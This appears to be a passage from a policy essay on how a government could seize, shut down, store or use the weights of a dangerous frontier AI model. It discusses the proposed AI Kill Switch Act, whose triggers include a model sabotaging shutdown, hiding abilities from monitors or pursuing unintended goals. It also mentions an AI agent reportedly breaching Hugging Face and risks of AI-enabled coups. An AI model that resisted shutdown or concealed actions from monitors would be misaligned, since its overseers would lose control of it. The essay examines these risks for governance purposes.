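Hegseth used the supply chain designation instead, but a threat alone may change a company's behaviour without a court ruling. In November 2026, officials reportedly considered using the same law to bring back Jensen Huang as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the law does not allow a president to make personnel changes at a private company, but one official thought it could force Nvidia to shift production.

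In September, Trump said existing laws were enough to rein in AI, while experts warned that nobody had tried Cold War tools on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). One of those tools, the Defense Production Act, was due to expire on 11 December under the extension published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Congress has let the act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, and then renewed it.

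A developer may also give the government access voluntarily. Under the executive order of 2 June, the NSA assesses a model's hacking abilities through a classified process. If the model qualifies, its developer is expected to let the government use it for 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration would have needed a statute to make this compulsory. The order does not specify why the government needs the 30 days, or whether its access then ends. The article warns that a model could stay indefinitely with the government and a few chosen companies. That would resemble the outcome of an exploitative seizure, although the developer would have agreed to it and might never hand over the weights.

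### Taking the weights

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Unpublished weights are probably trade secrets, so the developer would have a good claim to payment.

The president would still need legal authority to take a model's weights. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor any statute had given him that power. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Narrower laws still allow the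 government to take over a plant in some circumstances, such as when a manufacturer refuses a military order, but applying one of them to a file of numbers would require an aggressive legal argument.

Having to pay compensation might deter the government less than expected. If the government copied the weights and kept its copy secret, the developer could go on selling access and might have trouble proving a large loss. If the government also shut the developer down, it would destroy the business and owe far more. A government that only wanted to use the model would therefore have a financial reason to leave the original with the developer, which would not make the model less dangerous.

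Forfeiture requires no payment, but it requires a link to a crime or another violation. If police caught a thief with stolen weights on a drive, they could seize the drive, but the developer would still own the model and could object if the government kept the copy. If the developer had broken the law, prosecutors might try to forfeit the weights as property used in the offence. If they succeeded, the government would own the weights and might keep them for official use, as police do with forfeited cars.

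| Power | What the authority can do | Does it get a copy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls | Stop foreigners from receiving controlled technology, perhaps including remote access | No |
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | No |
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | Get service ahead of other customers | No, only access |
| Defense Production Act, compelled contracts | Demand supply on its own terms | Perhaps, if the weights count as something the company supplies |
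| Executive order of June 2026 | Use a model for 30 days before other partners get it, if the developer agrees | Only if the developer provides one |
| Taking with compensation | Acquire the weights for public use, if a statute allows it | Yes |
| Forfeiture | Become the owner after a legal violation | Yes |

### Two precedents for state control

Congress has put an entire technology under government ownership before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over the wartime bomb project. The commission became the owner of all fissionable material in the country and, apart from some research facilities, of the plants that produced it. The act entitled private owners of such material to compensation. It also banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material. Information about these subjects became *restricted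 data*, which people could not freely share even if they had discovered it themselves.

After taking control of the technology, the government kept using it, and the commission went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons. Companies and universities ran many of the commission's plants and laboratories under contract, so it did not have to employ everyone who worked on the weapons. Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954 and fissionable material in 1964.

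The 1946 act is an imperfect model for AI. The government had paid for almost all of the bomb project, so it had little private industry to buy out, whereas frontier developers belong to investors and have customers around the world. Inspectors can also account for uranium much better than for model weights. Even for the bomb, government ownership and secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. The act had shut out the British scientists who had helped with the wartime project, but they kept the knowledge they had gained from it.

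Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can tell the patent office that publishing an invention would harm national security. The office then withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. Each order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly, and about 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Inventors can claim compensation for the harm caused by an order and for the government's use of the invention, so Congress evidently expected agencies to use some of the inventions they kept secret.

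This law would rarely affect weights, which developers keep secret rather than patent, but it could affect a patent application for a new training method. Unlike the 1946 act, the law leaves the inventor in possession of the invention, so it is closer to a shutdown order than to a seizure. But the government already has what it needs to use the invention, because the patent application describes how it works. A shutdown order would not provide that information.

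### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create an explicit American power to shut down a frontier model. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill is meant to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or stop them.

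The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after any of the following, unless it happened in structured testing:

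- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

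The last trigger is very broad because it has no minimum level of harm. It could cover an agent that deleted files to finish a task faster, although the secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident. But the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have counted, because the concern was that people would misuse the model, and nobody had reported any damage.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The secretary would have to verify that the company had complied and report to Congress the reasons for the order.

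Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day and could, in principle, pay the fine and keep operating. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

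A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, which investigators might need to find out what went wrong. But the bill contains no rule on when the company may delete the weights, or on whether an agency may copy or use them. The bill also lets the secretary subpoena documents, and an agency might argue that these include the weights, since the bill leaves that unclear.

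The secretary would act through the director of CISA, which reportedly had full access to Mythos Preview in June, and would have to consult the Director of National Intelligence, whose agencies have obvious uses for such models. Officials who might want a model for their own agencies would therefore help decide whether to stop it. The bill requires a kill switch only from organisations that earn money from a model, so an agency that ran its own copy would not have to maintain one.

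The bill also leaves out some private systems. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had breached the platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have covered that breach, because it began in an internal test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

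### What a copy of the weights is worth

An agency with the right chips and software could run a seized model the day it received the weights. Captured technology has seldom been so easy to use. The Soviets, for example, needed more than two years and German help to launch rebuilt V-2s. But to turn the weights into a working service, the agency would need software to spread the model across many chips, tools that let the model search files or run code, and staff who could tell a fault in the model from a fault in the setup.

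It would also need many more chips to use the model widely than to run one copy. Suppose that a group of eight chips can handle 50 tasks at once. An agency that wanted to run 5,000 tasks at once would need 800 chips. (These numbers are invented, and real figures vary a great deal with the model and the task.)

A copy also becomes outdated quickly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, calls access to an existing system "a depreciating asset". The system would fall behind the best commercial models within a quarter, and within a year it might be worse than what capable hobbyists could run at home.

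To see how much delay would matter, suppose that a model's lead over what a rival has is worth one unit a month at first and shrinks steadily to nothing over *T* months. If the government needs *d* months to obtain the model and get it working, the value that remains is

(*T* − *d*)² / 2*T*.

In early 2026, jhallard estimated that American laboratories led their Chinese competitors by about seven months. With *T* = 7, a model that the government can use immediately is worth 3.5 units, compared with about 1.8 after a two-month delay and about 0.6 after four months. A court order that blocked the transfer for three months could destroy most of the value.

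The formula measures only the lead. An old model can still do everything it could before, and for some military work reliability matters more than having the newest system. A model that finds flaws in an opponent's software remains useful until the opponent repairs them. A regulator that seized a model to stop the developer from using it may also care little that the seized copy is losing value.

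The seized copy would also take longer to become outdated if the government halted frontier development at every other company in the country. The government would keep its lead over those companies, though not over foreign rivals. A safety regulator could have excellent reasons for such a halt, but an intelligence agency that held the best remaining model would benefit from it even if the danger had passed.

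### Would coercion ruin the laboratory?

A government that wanted to stay ahead would also need the next model, and therefore the developer's staff to build it. In a thought experiment by jhallard, the Pentagon uses its legal powers to get Claude without contractual limits. The model still refuses some military requests because training built the refusals into its weights. After a legal fight, the government makes Anthropic retrain it.

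The company obeys but takes twice as long as usual. People stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave, probably starting with those who work on the model's values. Many of them are already rich, and Californian law lets them join a competitor at once. Their teams reorganise. Investors begin to worry that the government might take the company's technology, and with less money, the company cannot pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for seats on the board, but new security rules slow the work further, leaving the government in control of a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

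The scenario is plausible, but each step depends on the one before. If there were six steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have only a 26% chance of happening. Some damage could occur even if the sequence were not completed, and losing a few important researchers might be enough to end a laboratory's lead.

Anthropic still released new frontier models in 2026 despite the government's ban and the June directive, which counts against the idea that political risk alone would quickly ruin a laboratory. Its experience is weak evidence about forced retraining, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands and its employees did not have to do work they objected to.

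A government that had the weights might also avoid the confrontation over retraining, because a small team of its own specialists might be able to weaken the model's refusals without the original developers, as a thief could. The modified model could be less reliable, but the agency would not have to persuade a whole company to cooperate. The argument about staff cooperation is therefore much stronger against taking over a laboratory than against taking one copy of its model.

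Government ownership did not stop the atomic laboratories, which universities and companies ran, from producing advanced weapons for decades. But the government controlled the materials and the secrets, so an American physicist who wanted to design bombs had nowhere else to work. An AI researcher can move to a competitor. A government could make moving harder by taking over every frontier developer, at far greater expense, or by restricting researchers' visas, which might drive some of the best researchers abroad.

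jhallard also offers the most serious reply, which is that laboratories are trying to automate their own research, and each success makes them less dependent on people who can resign. A laboratory with 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but if 15 executives supervised mostly automated research, the government could put pressure on them much as it does on the managers of a defence contractor. A government that waited might therefore gain control without losing the ability to develop frontier models. Nobody knows how soon that would be possible, since the judgement of the last few researchers may be the hardest thing to automate.

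The government can also influence companies without nationalising them, by offering contracts, loan guarantees or faster data centre permits to those that cooperate. More staff would stay than under nationalisation, but jhallard warns that laboratories might then compete to please officials instead of to build the best models.

### Theft from the government

Seizing a copy of a model creates another place from which it can be stolen. Suppose someone has a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 2% chance of stealing them from any one government site. If the chances are independent, one government copy raises the total annual risk from 5% to about 7%, and copies at five agencies raise it to about 14%. These figures are invented, but they show how a government could increase the risk of theft even if it guarded each copy better than the company did.

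Moving the model to a secure government site and deleting it everywhere else would reduce the risk in this example to 2%, but the government could not be sure the developer had deleted every copy. If the weights stayed with the developer, it would have less reason to pay for guarding a model it may no longer earn money from. The Kill Switch Act would require the developer to preserve the weights but contains no specific standard for protecting them.

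In one respect, a stolen model could be worse than EternalBlue, the exploit that the NSA lost. Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but no patch would remove a model's general ability to find new flaws. However, a stolen model becomes less dangerous as defenders get better ones, so theft would do the most harm soon after the seizure. That is also when the agencies would have the most reason to share the model among themselves.

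## Rules for what happens to a seized AI model

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave open whether an agency could use a model that the government had shut down. Congress could settle this before any seizure. Settling it afterwards would be harder, because agencies would know what the model could do for them.

### Reasons to keep a copy

The best reason to keep a dangerous model is that someone else will probably build a similar one soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Defenders with a copy of the American model could spend those months learning how it attacks and repairing the flaws it finds. Scher and colleagues, who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence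 Research Institute, doubt that defence will be enough in general. They accept that people may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period before then when AI can break into them. Giving defenders a copy of the model might shorten that period.

A model can also be evidence. If it has caused damage, investigators may need to run it again under the same conditions to find out whether the developer, a user or the model's training was at fault. Switzerland nearly lost a prosecution by destroying the Tinner files before the trial.

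Intelligence agencies would also argue that rivals will use such models whatever the United States does. That may well be true, but the argument would justify keeping every capable model indefinitely, so it doesn't help in deciding which ones to keep.

A government may also guard a model better than its developer can. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. That is a reason for the government to guard the weights, which it could do at the company's own data centre without running the model.

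### The danger of a single holder

When a government takes a model away from everyone else and keeps it, a few officials gain an ability that nobody else can match. Scher and colleagues cite *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. A group whose AI systems could do their work would need fewer of them.

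A related danger comes from some proposals to merge all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every cognitive task, into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons why a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and fewer people could detect that someone had secretly trained the model to be loyal to them. The project would have no competitors forcing it to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also probably work more closely with the government than any one of several companies would.

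The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. A single project could have built-in checks, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

Seizing one model is much less drastic than merging every laboratory, because other developers keep their own models. The difference shrinks if the regulator also stops those developers, as a safety regulator might have to if they were about to build the same kind of model. A model that can break into computers could also help its holder gain other kinds of power, for example by reading political opponents' messages or stealing another company's model weights.

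### One model under four rules

Suppose a company finishes a model that can break into most well-defended networks within hours. A regulator orders the company to stop offering it, and the company complies. A week later, an intelligence agency asks for a copy to test government networks and watch a hostile state's hackers. Two competitors will probably have similar models in six months. Suppose also that Congress has passed a law that allows the government to take the weights and contains one of the following rules.

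Under *deletion by default*, the regulator orders the company to erase the weights unless an agency proves to the regulator within, say, 30 days that it has a specific need for them. Inspectors could watch the company wipe its machines but could not rule out another copy, so the regulator would also have to check that nobody was running the model. The rule gives no agency a reason to want the next seizure. Deletion could fail if someone had hidden a copy, or if an agency that tested the model before its release had already made one. Even if deletion worked, it would gain only six months unless the regulator also stopped the two competitors, and defenders would enter that period without having studied the model.

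*Sealed storage* keeps the choice open. An independent custodian holds one encrypted copy, and the company deletes the rest. The law could divide the key among the custodian, a judge and an auditor who reports to Congress, so that any two of them could open the file but none could do so alone. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing to a request, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least two would agree is

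3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If one president could dismiss two of the keyholders, the chances would not be independent, and the risk could be close to 5% again, or higher.

An auditor could confirm that the sealed file was intact by computing its *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and comparing it with the code recorded on the day of the seizure. A matching hash would not rule out that someone had copied the file. The more likely failure is a gradual one, in which the agency first asks for one urgent test, then a second, and then a permanent connection.

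*Defensive use only* would let a civilian agency such as CISA run the model on a secure site to find flaws in American software and networks. The regulator would approve each kind of task. The intelligence agency would get half of what it requested, since it could ask for a test of its own networks but would not get the weights.

A list of flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. If the site found a flaw in January and told the software's maker in July, spies could use the flaw for six months and call the search defensive. The rule would therefore need to set a short deadline for reporting every flaw, and officials could not keep some secret, as the equities review lets them do. Auditors could compare the model's output with the makers' receipts. If the model had found 900 flaws and the makers had received 860, someone would have to account for the other 40. But auditors could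 not check what an analyst remembered and repeated to a colleague. Officials might also stretch the word "defensive", as the American government arguably did with its copies of a Soviet germ bomb.

Under *unrestricted state use*, the agency gets its copy, and its director decides how to use it within the ordinary law on secret operations. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees could ask questions, but the public could check almost nothing. The benefit could be large and immediate if the model let the agency track hackers preparing an attack. The agency could also lose the model to a thief, as the NSA lost EternalBlue, or use it against people in its own country. Every other developer would learn that an alarming test result might lead to an intelligence agency getting its model.

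A few months of defensive use looks like the best of the four options for this model, because defenders have limited time before competitors catch up. Deletion would be more attractive if no competitor were close, since it might then keep the ability out of everyone's hands for years. Either choice depends on the regulator's estimate of how far behind competitors are, which could easily be wrong.

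### Safeguards and how similar ones failed

Whoever decides whether to seize a model should not be someone who would later use it. When ICE wanted spyware in 2026, the agency's own acting director certified that using it complied with the president's order. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a stronger safeguard for a government project to build AGI, and it would also suit a seized model. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over important decisions, and the staff who measured the risk would be separate from those who managed it. But the board might depend on intelligence agencies for information about rivals, and those agencies could exaggerate the threat.

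Written criteria might have prevented the Japanese cyclotrons from being destroyed because of a misread order. An order to seize a model should specify which ability justified the seizure, what evidence the regulator had, who may run the model and what would end the custody. Such criteria are hard to write. Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed government and company frameworks for reporting dangerous abilities and found none that fully specified both the abilities and the tests for detecting them.

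Authorities can easily set a time limit and then extend it. The World Health Assembly authorised "temporary retention" of the two smallpox virus collections until 2002 at the latest, and both still exist. A limit on a seized model would be firmer if the custodian had to delete the model by the deadline unless a body that did not use it voted for an extension.

A short limit also makes sense because the value of defensive use falls quickly. Suppose that there are 1,000 serious flaws and that the model finds half of the remaining ones each month. It finds 500 in the first month, then 250, 125 and about 62. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each month that someone steals the copy, and that a theft would do as much harm as leaving 5,000 flaws unrepaired. The expected cost of keeping the model is then 100 flaws a month, so the government should delete it after three months. With a 0.5% chance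 of theft, the cost is 25 flaws a month, and the government should keep it for five. (All these numbers are invented, and the harm from a theft would in reality shrink as defenders repaired more flaws.)

A log of each use could have settled what the United States did with Libya's centrifuges. The user should not keep the only log, because it might destroy it, as Switzerland's intelligence service destroyed correspondence it should have kept. A log of a model's use would also need careful protection, because it would contain every flaw the model had found.

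Reports to legislators fail when they leave out important facts, as the Swiss fact sheet of 2007 left out Crypto AG. A useful report would name the model, everyone who held a copy and each type of use. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Staff could raise objections through a formal channel, where someone else would represent them so that they could remain anonymous. Under the proposal, the reports would go to the project's leaders and auditors, but Congress could ask for them too.

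Urgent news, such as a report of a theft, would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Court review depends on what evidence judges see and how soon they rule. The Tokyo tribunal could not properly consider the crimes of Unit 731 because American officials withheld the evidence. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's supply chain label about seven months after the Pentagon applied it, and by one estimate American laboratories were ahead of Chinese ones by roughly the same amount of time. A judge should therefore have to approve the transfer of a model in advance, after hearing from the developer's lawyer, who should be cleared to see the secret evidence.

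Compensation came too late for the German specialists whom the Americans evacuated in 1945, because it soon lost most of its value. For a seized model, the source of the money matters as well as the timing. If a central fund pays, the agency has no financial reason not to request a copy. If the agency pays, it has to weigh the model against other things it could buy. One objection is that paying a company for a model too dangerous to sell rewards the company for building it. A law could address this by covering the developer's costs of cooperating but not profits it could never lawfully have earned.

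### What a draft international agreement would allow

These rules bind only one government, and its rivals would want to know what it had kept. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Their draft is still useful here because it sets detailed terms for technology that states would stop developing but keep.

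The draft would let existing models keep running. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Older models could receive no more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup>. The developers of many of them had published the weights, so nobody could stop people from using those models. The authors also judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that if someone trained a model that was catastrophically dangerous to run, governments would also have to control its use, which would be much more intrusive.

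Chips would go into supervised custody. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for the set in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. The authors suggest that the American government could use its power to take property for public purposes and compensate the owners. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. The authors preferred monitoring the chips to destroying them because it would preserve the benefits of existing AI. They had considered destruction because a state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild.

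As a last resort, the draft would let a member seize or disable the chips of a state or company that was trying to build superintelligence. The member would have to publish its reasons and could not use the threat as a pretext for taking resources, but the article on these actions has no rule about who may use the seized chips. A state that left the agreement would have to disable its large clusters or send them to a place approved by the Executive Council. The council would start with only the United States and China, so two states with an obvious use for the chips would decide where they went.

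Model weights get somewhat better protection, because a state would need the owner's consent to access a model it had not trained. But the agreement's technical body could demand copies of models from monitored training runs, including the finished version. Another article requires this body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. Unless negotiators make clear that "information" does not include weights, each country could argue that it was entitled to the other's models.

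### Why a rival would doubt the copy's keeper

If the agency in the example kept its copy and the United States then joined such an agreement, the agency could probably continue to run the model as an existing one. It could also retrain the model without approval to remove its remaining refusals, because that usually takes far fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

China would have good reason to worry. Under the draft, foreign inspectors could have less physical access to sensitive government facilities, and an intelligence agency would presumably use one of those. The agency might not even need a declared facility, because a cluster of sixteen H100 chips is just small enough to escape the rule and has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. Barnett also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

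A country could ask for a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. Each country could face at most 20 of these a year, and the Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own agency. A refusal would look suspicious, but a government might also refuse in order to protect unrelated secrets. Scher and colleagues rely partly on satellites, spies and whistleblowers to fill this gap. These would help most with large data centres, which are hard to hide.

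Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are much easier to count than copies of a file. China would have doubts even if the model were deleted, and openly keeping a copy would add to them because, as with smallpox, an inspector who found the weights could no longer treat them as evidence of cheating.

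### Private control or public ownership

Some people would rather leave even a dangerous model with its developer. The Forethought research note points out that competing companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. A government can also regulate them without owning anything. The note adds that a single central project might be harder to steal from but also a more attractive target. These are strong arguments against giving an intelligence agency free use of the model, but weaker ones against giving it to a custodian who cannot run it.

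Private control can also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten people at a company would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. In the example, only one company has the hacking model, so leaving the weights there would leave a few unelected people with an unmatched hacking ability. Competition would reduce their power only once the other two companies had caught up, and by then there would be three dangerous models.

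Supporters of public ownership could object that the four rules do not go far enough. They might argue that a technology too dangerous to sell should belong to the public from the start, and that its benefits should not depend on whether a company can profit from it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project run by several countries, but its author worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, and is not confident that it would be better than well-regulated private development.

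Public ownership would not settle who within the government could run the model, or for what purpose. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a project that reaches AGI first and then improves its systems very quickly. The project might give power back to others by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but only if it chose to. A hacking model gives its holder far less power than such a project would have, but legislators would still find it easier to set conditions before the agency had its copy than to take the copy back.
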